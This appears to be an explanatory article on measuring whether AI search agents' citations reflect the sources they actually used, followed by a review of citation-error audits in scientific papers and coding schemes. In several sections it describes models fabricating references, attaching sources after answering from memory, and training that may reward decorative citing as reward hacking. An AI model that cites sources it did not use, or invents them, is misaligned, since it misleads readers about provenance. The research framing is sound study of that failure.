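# Measuring whether AI search agents cite sources faithfully or decoratively

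## What a citation in an AI answer claims

An AI search agent is a language model that retrieves documents, often over many steps, and writes an answer that cites them. Some agents look up a single fact on the web. Others, which companies sell as "deep research" agents, work for several minutes and write long reports. The citations usually appear as links or numbered markers after individual sentences. Like footnotes in a scholarly article, they let a reader who doubts a statement check it against the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call such a marker "a promise about provenance", because a reader who follows it expects to find where the sentence came from.

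A search agent's citations can mislead readers in several ways. The agent may cite a page that does not exist, or a real page that contains no evidence for the sentence. It may also cite a page that fully supports the sentence, even though the sentence came from somewhere else, usually from what the model learned in training. Much of the research on cited answers is about detecting these failures. One possible explanation for them is that training has rewarded models for answers that look well sourced.

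### How a search agent produces a cited answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the text before it. This text, called the context, includes the user's question, any instructions and any documents the surrounding system has added. The model also draws on its parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its numerical weights during training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages that may be relevant to the question and adds them to the context so that the model can answer from them. Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that there is still a risk the model will answer from its training data instead.

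Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model issues the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and return the address, title and text of a Wikipedia page. The text goes into the model's context, and the model either searches again or writes its answer. In this example, it writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and adds a citation with the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the relevant passage.

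Those 150 characters include Shannon's dates but end before any mention of a birthplace. The sentence cites one source for two factual statements, so it contains two claim–citation pairs, the basic unit researchers use to count citations. The excerpt confirms the date, but a reader who has only the response cannot tell whether Petoskey came from further down the Wikipedia page or from the model's memory. Anthropic's example only illustrates a data format, but readers of real answers face the same problem.

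In many systems, the model generates the citation marker just as it generates the rest of the text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) measured how strongly a model with 8 billion parameters favoured citing by comparing its next-token scores for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The choice depended heavily on whether the same name occurred in both the document and the question.

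Systems also differ in when they add citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes generation-time citation, in which a model writes the text and citations together, from post-hoc citation, in which a system drafts the text and then adds or checks citations in a second pass. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers. Of the approaches that relied on outside documents, 58% retrieved them before writing, 18% looked for sources only after writing, and 20% used documents supplied by the user. In the remaining 4%, the model decided during writing when to retrieve more, which is closest to how current search agents work.

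A source that a system finds only after the draft is complete cannot have shaped the draft. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore regard such post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design. Yet Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses. Their annotators found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with post-hoc citations, against 69% of answers with generation-time citations. The two judgements are compatible because Wallat and colleagues asked whether the claim came from the source, and a source can back a claim that came from elsewhere.

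Some agents mix the two designs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a system in which several subagents search independently and a lead agent combines their findings. A separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the report and the documents to decide where citations belong. The subagents retrieve the documents before the report exists, so a document may well have shaped the sentence that cites it. But the CitationAgent matches sentences to sources afterwards, and the source it picks may not be the one the sentence came from.

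### Four questions about a citation

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its source exists. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, describes references that match the format and style of real ones but point to papers that don't exist. Software can rule this out when a developer supplies the documents in advance. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature that does this, guarantees that every citation points to a valid place in one of those documents, but not that the passage there supports the claim.

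A source supports a claim if it contains evidence for that claim. A person can check this by reading both, and researchers often automate the check with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, Peng and Feng (2026) also ask whether the source is adequate for what the reader intends to do, given its date, its study design and the population it covers. Adequacy is a property of the source, so an agent can report a weak study accurately.

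For a language model, reading a source can only mean that the source's text entered its context, and logs often show whether this happened. OpenAI's web search tool records searching, opening a page and searching within a page as separate actions. It can also return every URL the model consulted, a list often longer than the list of citations. But sometimes only part of a page enters the context. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool let the model write code that filters search results, so that only selected content gets through. A log entry for a page therefore does not show that the relevant paragraph entered the context.

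The hardest question is whether the model used the source, meaning that the source causally influenced the claim the model wrote. Van Dort and Heuss contrast "Could this source support the claim?" with "Did this source cause the claim?" Anyone who has the source and the claim can assess support, but use depends on how the model produced the claim in a particular run, and two runs can produce the same words in different ways. The answers to the four questions are also largely independent. A model can cite from memory a real paper that supports its claim without having opened it, and it can open a page, take nothing from it and still cite it.

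### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues combine these questions into a definition. Let *s* be a statement that the model generated and *A* the set of documents it retrieved as context. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s* (they call this "correctness"), and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Because *A* contains only documents retrieved for this answer, a real page that the model cites from its memory of training data does not meet the definition, however well it supports the claim.

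Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has retrieved two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 contains only a remark that Berlin has the best night-life. The model correctly answers "Berlin". The table lists the kinds of citation it might give. The last row applies the definition to a case outside their example.

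| How the answer and its citation arose | Support | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes the answer from Document 1 and cites it | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| The model answers from memory, finds that Document 1 agrees and cites it | Yes | No | Correct, for the wrong reason |
| The model answers from memory, finds the word "Berlin" in Document 2 and cites it | No | No | Wrong, for the wrong reason |
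| Document 2 influences the answer, and the model cites it | No | Yes | Incorrect, though the model used the source |
| The model cites a Document 3 that it never retrieved | Unknown | No | Fails at the outset |

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then attaches a source that seems to fit. The resulting citation can be identical to a faithful one. Comparing the answer with the documents can't distinguish the two, so a test has to intervene in the process that produces the citation. Wallat and colleagues did this by inserting a model's own words into other passages and checking whether its citations moved to those passages.

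If Berlin is the right answer and Document 1 confirms it, the difference hardly matters to a reader who checks this one fact. It matters more to a reader who treats the citation as a reason to skip the check. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned with law and medicine, where documents are complex and support is hard to judge. The difference also matters for a statistical reason. As Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused*, a model that picks its citations after writing picks passages that agree with what it wrote. The agreement is then little evidence that the claim is true, and a check for support will pass because the passages were chosen to agree.

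This definition is hard to apply. Wallat and colleagues derive a test from it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. The second option makes the test hard to fail, because a model that still answers "Berlin" after the edit may have ignored Document 1 all along or may have relied on it until the edit made it implausible. Abbas and colleagues use a simpler rule, which treats a claim as coming from memory if the model repeats it after the edit. Their rule gives every case a definite label but doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

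From here on, *support* means that the cited source contains evidence for the claim, *use* means that the source causally influenced the claim, and a *faithful* citation has both. Other papers define faithfulness differently. In many earlier papers, "answer faithfulness" means support. Van Dort and Heuss define citation faithfulness as use alone, while Wallat and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues also require support.

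### When a citation is decorative

A decorative citation is one that a model attaches because it makes an answer look sourced, so that its presence does not depend on whether the source supports the claim. This can be put as a testable condition: the citation would appear whether or not the source supported the claim. For a claim *c* and a source *d*, the quantity of interest is the difference

P(model cites *d* for *c*, given that *d* supports *c*) − P(model cites *d* for *c*, given that it does not).

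Citations track support if the difference is close to 1, and they are decorative if it is close to 0 while both probabilities are high. If both probabilities are near 0, the model seldom cites. Measuring the difference takes repeated runs or many pairs, because in a single answer, a model that cites indiscriminately may happen to cite a source that supports its claim.

Suppose an experimenter edits Document 1 so that it names Bonn as Germany's capital. If the model now answers "Bonn" and cites Document 1, it has followed the source. If it answers "Berlin" without a citation, its citation depended on whether the document supported the answer. If it answers "Berlin" and still cites Document 1, it is citing a document that no longer supports the answer. Abbas and colleagues made similar edits to the passages they gave six models. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, between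 89% and 100% of the claims that kept the original value still carried a citation, although no passage now contained that value. Claims that followed the edited passages carried citations about as often. However, at most 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory, so the result applies to a minority of claims and does not mean that most citations are decorative.

Decoration and post-rationalization overlap, but they are not the same. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" from memory, then looks for a document that confirms it, and would leave the citation out if it found none. The citation is post-rationalized because the model didn't use the document to reach its answer. It is not decorative, though, because the model includes it only if the document supports the answer.

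Citations can also be wrong through random error, as when a model confuses two neighbouring documents and prints the wrong number. These errors make citations less accurate, but the model is still more likely to add a citation when a source supports the claim. Some random errors leave out a citation that belonged there, whereas decoration mostly errs by making an answer look better sourced than it is.

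Lack of knowledge is a more serious rival explanation, because a model may cite a wrong source only because it cannot find or understand the right one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of fabricated citations, compares requests for real but obscure citations with requests that have no valid answer. A model that fabricates only because it cannot retrieve sources should behave similarly on both, since it cannot produce a valid citation for either. If the fabrication is instead reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, the study predicts a difference, because the honest answers to the two requests differ. However, the comparison would miss a model that had learned to supply a citation no matter what, since it would also behave the same way on both.

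The definition also does not require intent to deceive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* includes fabricated references, undisclosed reliance on memory and real papers cited for claims they do not support in its taxonomy of deception, but each of these can occur without any aim of misleading a reader. Peng and Feng likewise define health misinformation by its content and its effect on judgement, and reserve "disinformation" for established cases of deliberate deception. Training can make such behaviour more frequent without giving the model any aim to mislead. The definition does require a link to appearance. Citing sources regardless of whether they support the claims is only partial evidence of that link, because a prompt that demands a citation after every sentence, as Khan and Bhuyan's does, could produce this behaviour by itself.

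### What training pays for

Preference data are records of which of two answers a rater chose. To collect them, a developer has a model write two answers to a prompt and asks a person or another language model which is better. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but often no reason for the choice. If a rater chooses an answer with six links over one with none, the record doesn't show whether the rater chose it because of the links or whether the rater opened any of them.

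Developers use such records to train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single score, *r*, for an answer to a prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead for answer 1 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the raters' actual choices become probable. Developers then have the chatbot write new answers, score them with the reward model and update the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the answer has no access to the pages behind the links. It can learn that raters tend to choose answers with links, but it has no direct way to learn whether a given page supports a given claim.

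Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check. For a search agent, a program typically compares the final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. Khan and Bhuyan examine three agents trained this way, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose reward does not depend on whether citations are faithful. When only the answer is checked, "Berlin" receives the same reward whether the agent cites Document 1, the night-life page or nothing at all. Such a reward gives a model no direct incentive to cite either decoratively or faithfully. If a developer adds a citation check to the reward, the incentive depends on whether that check measures presence, support or use.

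The central question is whether rewarding answers that look sourced teaches models to add decorative citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* starts from the premise that preference training does reward such answers, and argues that, if so, training has pushed models towards fabrication and scale alone would not remove it. For training to have this effect, raters or reward models would have to favour citations even when the sources do not support the claims, and training would have to carry that preference into what models write. A model might also have acquired the habit before any reward training, by imitating human texts with careless references. Researchers can distinguish these causes by comparing the same model before and after reward training, but not from the finished product's error rate alone.

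## How citations in scientific papers are audited, and how often they fail

Doubts about decorative citations predate language models. F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers that the reference numbers in medical articles "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) traces the start of systematic research on the question to this warning.

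Researchers who audit citations compare statements in published papers with the sources cited for them. They call each claim–citation pair a "quotation", even if the author only paraphrased the source. A quotation error occurs when the source does not say what the citing author attributes to it, so misspelt names and wrong page numbers do not count. These audits measure how often human experts, writing for peer-reviewed journals, cite sources that do not support their claims.

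### An audit from start to finish

De Lacey, Record and Wade carried out what was probably the first such audit in medicine, *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?* (1985). They chose six journals: three general, two specialist and one that published many reviews. In the first 1984 issue of each, they marked every passage that quoted, summarized or referred to another author's work, then randomly selected 50 of these passages per issue. The sample of 300 included passages from research articles, reviews, editorials and letters.

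One of two radiologists compared each passage with its source. The radiologists sent highly specialized passages to experts, and where an author had cited an intermediate source, they tried to trace the original. One paper stated that in the mid-1960s about 6–9% of all pre-school children poisoned themselves, and cited a 1965 article. That article had taken the figure from an older study of children aged 1 to 4 in one urban population in 1957–8. Researchers call this a secondary citation, and in this case the loss of detail changed the claim.

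The team graded each passage as precisely correct, trivially wrong, slightly misleading or seriously misleading. They graded it as trivial when one author wrote "42 patients" where the source had "42 abscesses in 40 patients". Another author wrote that mortality from liver abscesses had fallen to 8% in patients who received antibiotics and adequate drainage. The team graded this as misleading because the figure applied only to patients with a single abscess, and 71% of those with several died. A seriously misleading passage, in a letter, stated that several studies had shown immediate memory span to be intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. One of its two sources was about rehabilitation after brain injury and did not mention patients with the syndrome.

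De Lacey and colleagues found errors in 45 of the 300 passages, or 15%, and 12% were at least slightly misleading. The error rate ranged from 10% in the *Lancet* to 20% in the *British Medical Journal*. They could not obtain 21 of the sources through ordinary interlibrary loan but left these in the total as if they were correct. Without them, the rate is 45 out of 279, or 16%.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), who have studied quotation errors for years, make what the usual definitions would class as a minor error when they retell the Korsakoff case in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. They describe the claim as based on "sources that did not mention the condition at all", but according to the original article, this was true of only one of the two sources.

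Later auditors have mostly followed the same steps, but many sample entries from the reference list rather than passages from the text, and then find where the paper cites them. If a paper cites an entry several times, the auditor has to decide which passage to grade. Mogull looked at ten studies that faced this choice. Four reported the most serious error, one reported the least serious, one used the first passage, and four did not explain their rule. Reporting the most serious error makes papers look worse than grading a randomly chosen passage would.

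An audit's result can depend more on which citations are sampled than on any later step. *MyCites* (Hosseini, Eve and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit by Stang, who had published a critique of a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. Of 100 randomly selected papers that cited the critique, 94 presented it as supporting the scale. That figure is accurate for the critique but is a poor guide to citations in general, because authors tend to audit citations of their own work after noticing a problem. Baethge and Jergas therefore excluded all audits of a single cited paper.

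### How far raters agree

Ideally, two people grade each quotation independently and then settle disagreements by discussion. Early studies often did not do this. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, found that 25 of 28 studies had selected references at random, but only 15 had used at least two independent raters.

Some disagreements arise because the source is ambiguous. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, examined papers that credit a 1978 book chapter with a formula for combining speed and accuracy in psychological experiments. The chapter does not contain the formula, but its authors wrote in a 1983 book that it had suggested "the ratio of the two". A peer reviewer took "the two" to mean the measurements in the formula, while Liesefeld and colleagues took it to mean the theoretical quantities behind them. A rater who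 had only the 1983 book could reasonably have graded the credit as correct.

Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two raters each judge 100 quotations, and each marks 20 as wrong. If each chose those 20 at random, both would mark about 4 quotations as wrong and 64 as right, agreeing on about 68. If they actually agree on 92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

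Correcting for chance agreement matters because most quotations are right, so even careless raters often agree. Mogull reports raw agreement between 83% and 90% in the studies that reported it. With the proportions in the example, 83% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.47.

Seven of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed reported kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. It averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. They regard this as good agreement, though raters may not have agreed as well in the 39 studies that reported no figure. Agreement also seems to depend on the severity of the error. According to Jergas and Baethge, kappa was only 0.26 for minor errors in the one study that calculated it separately for them. Raters seem to recognize a source that has nothing to do with the claim, but often disagree about whether a missing qualification is an error. Major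 error rates are therefore safer to compare across studies than total error rates.

### One quotation in six

Baethge and Jergas provide the most complete estimate for medicine. They combined 28 studies from their earlier review with 18 newer ones, covering 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. The studies came from 14 countries and 22 medical fields.

| Type of error | Studies | Average rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
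|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary citation | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

About one quotation in six contained some error, and about one in twelve cited a source that did not support the claim at all. The separate error types add up to more than the total because not every study reported the types separately.

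The confidence interval is for the average error rate across studies like these, which the review estimates fairly precisely. The prediction interval is the range where the rate in one further study would probably fall. A new audit of medical papers could therefore find errors in 5% of quotations or in 46% without contradicting the earlier audits.

Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in error rates over four decades. The estimated trend was almost exactly flat, but its confidence interval includes changes over ten years from an error rate of 16.9% to anywhere between about 13% and 20%. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, had slightly lower error rates, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The number of references in a paper made no clear difference.

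In Baethge's 2020 audit of psychiatric articles, 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message, 74% were of intermediate importance and 5% were negligible. This does not mean that the papers' conclusions were wrong, and Baethge and Jergas note that there is little firm evidence about the harm quotation errors do.

### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

In their first review, Jergas and Baethge estimated a total error rate of 25.4%. The estimate fell to 16.9% ten years later, almost entirely because the denominator changed.

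Suppose a paper lists 10 references. It cites seven of them once and three of them three times, which makes 16 quotations. An auditor finds three wrong quotations, two of which cite the same reference. There are at least three ways to report this:

| What the auditor reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quotations per quotation | 3 / 16 | 19% |
| Wrong quotations per reference | 3 / 10 | 30% |
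| References with at least one wrong quotation | 2 / 10 | 20% |

The second figure divides the number of passages in the text by the number of entries in the reference list, so it is not a true percentage. If all 16 quotations were wrong, it would be 160%. Many studies still reported it as a percentage, and the 2015 review used it whenever both figures were available.

Mogull had already pointed out that dividing errors by the number of references overstates the error rate when papers cite a reference more than once. In a dermatology study from the 1990s, auditors found 70 errors in quotations of 240 references, or 29%. But the papers cited those references 392 times, so the error rate per quotation was 18%. Across 15 studies of original research articles, Mogull calculated 0.241 errors per reference but an error rate of 14.5% per quotation. Ten of the studies had not reported the number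 of quotations, so Mogull estimated it from four others, in which papers cited each reference 1.66 times on average. Mogull's rate is also lower because it leaves out secondary citations wherever the studies reported them separately.

In 2025, Baethge and Jergas adopted the same approach. For 22 studies that gave only the number of references, they estimated 1.56 quotations per reference. Using this approach on the 28 studies behind their original figure of 25.4%, they got 17.0%.

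This correction may lower the error rate too much. If an auditor graded only one passage per reference, the number of references was the right denominator, and multiplying it by 1.56 adds quotations that nobody checked. Consistent with this, the 22 studies with an estimated denominator had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% in the other 24. Baethge and Jergas take the gap as a sign that their overall estimate is conservative. In their earlier review, the six studies that counted quotations directly gave a rate of 21.8%, though with a wide confidence interval of 10.5–40.0%. Reporting only the most serious error for each reference, however, biases the estimate upward. A range from one in six to one in five describes the evidence better than 16.9%.

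### Psychology, ecology and general science

Medicine has by far the most audits, but researchers in other fields have found similar error rates. In *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024) compared 3,347 claims in 89 articles from eight leading psychology journals with the cited findings. They judged that 81.2% of the claims were accurate, 9.3% left out important nuances, and 9.5% completely mischaracterized the research. Accuracy did not vary with the number of authors or the seniority of the first author.

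Their supplement, *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, shows how they made these distinctions. One article stated that joint replacement is a risk factor for chronic opioid use. In the cited study, over a third of the patients who took opioids before knee replacement were still taking them more than six months afterwards, but only a small fraction of the other patients were. The raters coded the claim as missing a qualification. Another article stated that research had "consistently demonstrated" a link between community connectedness and lower depression and anxiety. The cited study found that connectedness did not predict either once the analysis accounted for support from family and friends, so the raters coded the claim as inaccurate. A more lenient rater might have objected that two things can be related even if the relationship disappears after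 such an adjustment.

Todd and colleagues audited 306 citations in ecology, according to Hosseini and colleagues. In 7.2%, the source did not support the claim at all, and in 11.1% it could be interpreted differently, sometimes to mean the opposite. A further 5.6% were secondary citations. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found errors in 25%. Times Higher Education reported in *Quarter of citations in top journals 'wrong or misleading'* that the sample came from *Science*, *Nature* and three other prestigious journals, and that about half of the faulty citations were "impossible to substantiate".

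| Literature | Quotations checked | Any error | Most serious category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Baethge and Jergas) | 32,074 | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Psychology (Cobb and colleagues) | 3,347 | 18.8% | 9.5% |
| Ecology (Todd and colleagues, in Hosseini and colleagues) | 306 | 23.9% | 7.2% |
| General science (Smith and Cumberledge; Times Higher Education) | 250 | 25% | 12.9% |

The ecology total includes ambiguous sources, which other auditors might have accepted, and the two smaller samples have several percentage points of sampling error. These differences therefore do not show that ecologists cite less carefully than doctors.

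Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, avoided this problem by using one method for all disciplines. They collected citations from open-access journals, removed self-citations, and emailed the cited authors. Each author read a paragraph that cited their work and judged whether the work supported the statement. The 2,648 participants found errors in 16.6% of cases, with no significant difference between disciplines. Authors know their own articles better than any outside rater, but they may also be quicker to take offence, and those with a complaint may have been more willing to respond. Even so, this very different method produced nearly the same figure as the medical audits.

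Wakeling and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reported different error rates because their methods differed. Differences between journals probably contribute too. Mogull compares two audits of orthopaedic journals from about the same time, which reported error rates of 34% and 18%. For the two journals that appeared in both, the audits nearly agreed, with rates of 22.8% and 20.0% for one journal and 15.8% and 16.2% for the other.

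### What these audits miss

An audit that starts from citations cannot find claims that need a citation but lack one. Baethge and Jergas note that none of their 46 studies reported results on this kind of error. An author could score better by deleting the citations they were least sure of and keeping the claims.

Citation audits also miss selective citing. *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles* (Corneille, Havemann and colleagues, 2023) describes authors who cite mostly the studies that agree with them. Each citation can be accurate even though the overall picture is false. Corneille and colleagues think it is probably impossible to estimate how often authors leave out work they should have cited. Related evidence suggests that the problem is large. When papers cite a finding that other researchers have failed to replicate, only an estimated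 12% of the citations mention the failure.

Some cited sources are themselves wrong. De Lacey and colleagues describe a 1975 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which reported that post-mortem examinations had found heart disease in two marathon runners. The journal published a retraction a year later. One runner had never had a post-mortem, and there was no written record of findings for the other. In 1982, papers in two journals still relied on the original letter to support a claim that severe coronary disease caused half of all deaths in marathon runners. An auditor who compared those papers with the letter would have found that they described it accurately.

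The audits check whether a source supports a claim, but they don't show whether the author read the source before making the claim or wrote the claim first and looked for a reference later. They also don't establish motive. Baethge and Jergas list several innocent causes of error, including time pressure, misreading and revisions in which an author changes the text but not the references. The 16.9% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often scientists cite decoratively, because it includes honest mistakes and may leave out decorative citations that happen to support the claim.

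### From journal articles to AI answers

Most of the procedure carries over to AI answers. An evaluator can number every claim–citation pair in a set of answers, draw a random sample, have two people grade each pair independently, and report kappa separately for major and minor errors. The error rate should be calculated per pair, because a long report may cite the same web page a dozen times. Baethge and Jergas also advise allowing for more than one error per quotation.

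When the details of a reference were so wrong that nobody could find the source, Jergas and Baethge removed it from the denominator. This is the usual treatment, and it makes little difference if such cases are rare, but it does not suit AI search agents because language models sometimes invent references. Suppose that 10 out of 100 claim-citation pairs cite a source that does not exist, and 9 of the other 90 cite a real source that does not support the claim. Removing the invented sources gives an error rate of 10%, while counting them as failures gives 19%. The evaluator should report real pages behind a paywall separately, as unverifiable.

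A journal article is a fixed text, whereas a search agent may write a different answer each time it is asked the same question. An evaluator has to choose the questions and the number of runs, and these choices affect the result, as the choice of journals does in audits of medical papers. Web pages also change, so raters need a saved copy of the text the agent retrieved. Citations in the same answer are not independent, so a hundred citations from one report provide less evidence about an agent than one citation from each of a hundred reports.

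Qualified raters are also harder to find for search agents, because medical auditors usually grade papers in their own specialty, while people ask search agents about everything. Even within single fields, expert checking has kept samples small. Of 23 recent audits that Wakeling and colleagues reviewed, 19 covered fewer than 400 citations. These limits are a large part of why language models are appealing as judges.

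Some gaps in audits of scientific papers are easier to close for AI search agents. Evaluators can list every factual statement in an answer, including those without citations, and count how many needed a citation. They can also rerun the agent with an altered source to see whether the claim changes, which no auditor can do with a human author.

Published error rates for human authors vary so widely that an AI system with an error rate of 10% or 30% would fall within the range for medical papers. A fair comparison would therefore have the same raters grade human and AI texts on similar topics, without knowing which is which. The human texts should also predate the widespread use of AI in scientific writing. Baethge and Jergas, whose newest quotations are from 2022, suspect that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

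## Types of citation error and a coding scheme for AI answers

An overall error rate gives the same weight to citing an irrelevant source and miscopying a figure from a relevant one. These mistakes probably have different causes, so an evaluator who wants to distinguish careless citing from decorative citing has to record the type of each error.

### Content errors and source errors

Mogull separates content errors, in which the author misreports the source, from source errors, which are secondary citations. An author who cites a review article for somebody else's finding may still describe the finding accurately, so a source error is not evidence of whether the claim is accurate. Even so, about half the audits Mogull examined counted secondary citations as minor errors.

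A content error is major if the source fails to substantiate the claim, is unrelated to it or contradicts it. Mogull gives an example of each:

- An anatomy paper described heart muscles using "Victor's classification" for the left ventricle. The cited article contained no such classification and dealt with the right ventricle.
- Another paper cited an article on oesophageal cancer for the claim that alcohol increases the risk of the disease. The article was about treatment and did not discuss causes.
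- A third stated that its subjects had less lead in their blood than people with kidney damage usually have. In the cited experiment, rats poisoned when young still had damaged kidneys after their blood levels had returned to normal.

Minor errors are oversimplifications, generalizations and trivial inaccuracies. For example, one paper reported no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, citing a study that had found no association with breast cancer. Mogull classed 64.8% of content errors as major, but the share in individual audits ranged from 44% to 94%.

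### Seven kinds of error in biomedical papers

Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, used seven more specific labels. Their annotators, who were students in the life sciences, read the paragraph around each citation, looked for up to five relevant passages in the cited article and then chose a label. If several labels fitted, they were to choose the one highest in this list:

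| Label | Meaning | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict | The source contradicts the claim | 92 | 3.0% |
| Not substantiate | The source is relevant but does not support everything claimed | 243 | 7.9% |
| Irrelevant | The source contains nothing relevant to the claim | 217 | 7.1% |
| Oversimplify | The claim oversimplifies or overgeneralizes the finding | 111 | 3.6% |
| Misquote | A number or percentage is wrong | 38 | 1.2% |
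| Indirect | The source itself cites another work for the information | 82 | 2.7% |
| Etiquette | It is unclear what the author is citing the source for | 417 | 13.6% |
| Accurate | The claim is consistent with the source | 1,863 | 60.8% |

The first three labels are major errors and the next four are minor. Most have counterparts in the older audits. The "42 patients" that should have been 42 abscesses would be a misquote, and the child-poisoning figure taken from an intermediate article would be indirect. *Towards automatic detection of citation accuracy errors*, a set of slides by Sarol, Ming and colleagues, gives an example of a contradiction. A paper said that the mice in an earlier study did not express a certain human protein in the gut, but that study had found it there, most abundantly in the colon.

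Etiquette, a new category, mostly applies when an author puts a group of references such as "[2–5]" after a broad statement, so a reader cannot tell what each one contributes. Sarol and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of citation padding, which is adding references that the text does not need.

Of the 3,063 citations, 39.18% had some error and 18.02% had a major one, more than twice the averages of 16.9% and 8.0% that Baethge and Jergas calculated for medicine. Part of the difference comes from counting ambiguous groups of references as errors. If these 417 citations counted as correct, the total error rate would be 25.6%, but the rate of major errors would not change, so there must be other reasons for the difference.

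Sampling probably contributed to the error rate that Sarol and colleagues found. They started with 100 highly cited articles and chose papers that cited them more than once. Authors may cite a famous article out of habit, or for points it does not address, and this sample doesn't represent citations in general. They also excluded citations whose evidence was in a table, a figure or a supplement, which they describe as fairly common. Many of these were probably accurate, and leaving them out would raise the error rate. The exclusion may also help explain why they found so few misquoted numbers, since authors often take numbers from tables.

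The labels are uncertain. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was only 0.18 in the first phase and 0.31 in the second, compared with an average of 0.73 in the medical audits that reported it. Sarol and colleagues give several reasons for the low agreement. Evidence is hard to find in a long article, and different passages can lead to different labels. "Oversimplify" and "not substantiate" differ mainly in degree. The annotators did not always follow the order of priority, and they were not specialists in the papers' topics.

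The number of labels can't fully explain the low kappa. Suppose two annotators agreed perfectly on which citations were accurate but never on the type of error. With the proportions in the table, they would give the same label to 60.8% of citations, compared with 40.3% expected by chance. Kappa would then be (0.608 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) = 0.34, which is higher than the team achieved. If the proportions were similar in the articles used to measure agreement, the annotators must also have disagreed about whether some citations were wrong.

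The team responded by reviewing the labels. Pairs of annotators settled their differences on the first 30 articles. For the other 70, one person labelled each citation and a second checked it. A single annotator then went through the whole corpus. The review makes the labels more consistent, but partly by relying on one person's judgement, so the 18.02% is less certain than a sample of 3,063 suggests.

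### Errors made on purpose

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriCite, a dataset of 1,453 citations with nine categories of error. The categories are meant to cover mistakes by both human authors and language models. Two researchers each distorted 20 citations, compared the results to draft a list, and refined it using earlier schemes, including that of Sarol and colleagues. They then searched published papers for a real example of every category except "Other".

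| Category | Real example | Items in VeriCite |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric Error | A paper gives 32% for patients lost before HIV treatment; the source gives 23%, including early deaths | 85 |
| Opposite | The claim about mouse guts described above | 92 |
| Tortured Phrase | "Device getting to know algorithms" in place of "machine learning algorithms" | 47 |
| Entity Error | A paper names one diabetic eye disease; the source names another | 116 |
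| Over-Generalization | A paper cites a study of fly-ash concrete for the claim that science and technology affect human health | 74 |
| Over-Specific | A paper says that studies recommend three focus groups; the source only counted how many groups researchers had used | 61 |
| Partial Evidence | A paper links body-mass index to several diseases, including cancer; the source did not examine cancer | 25 |
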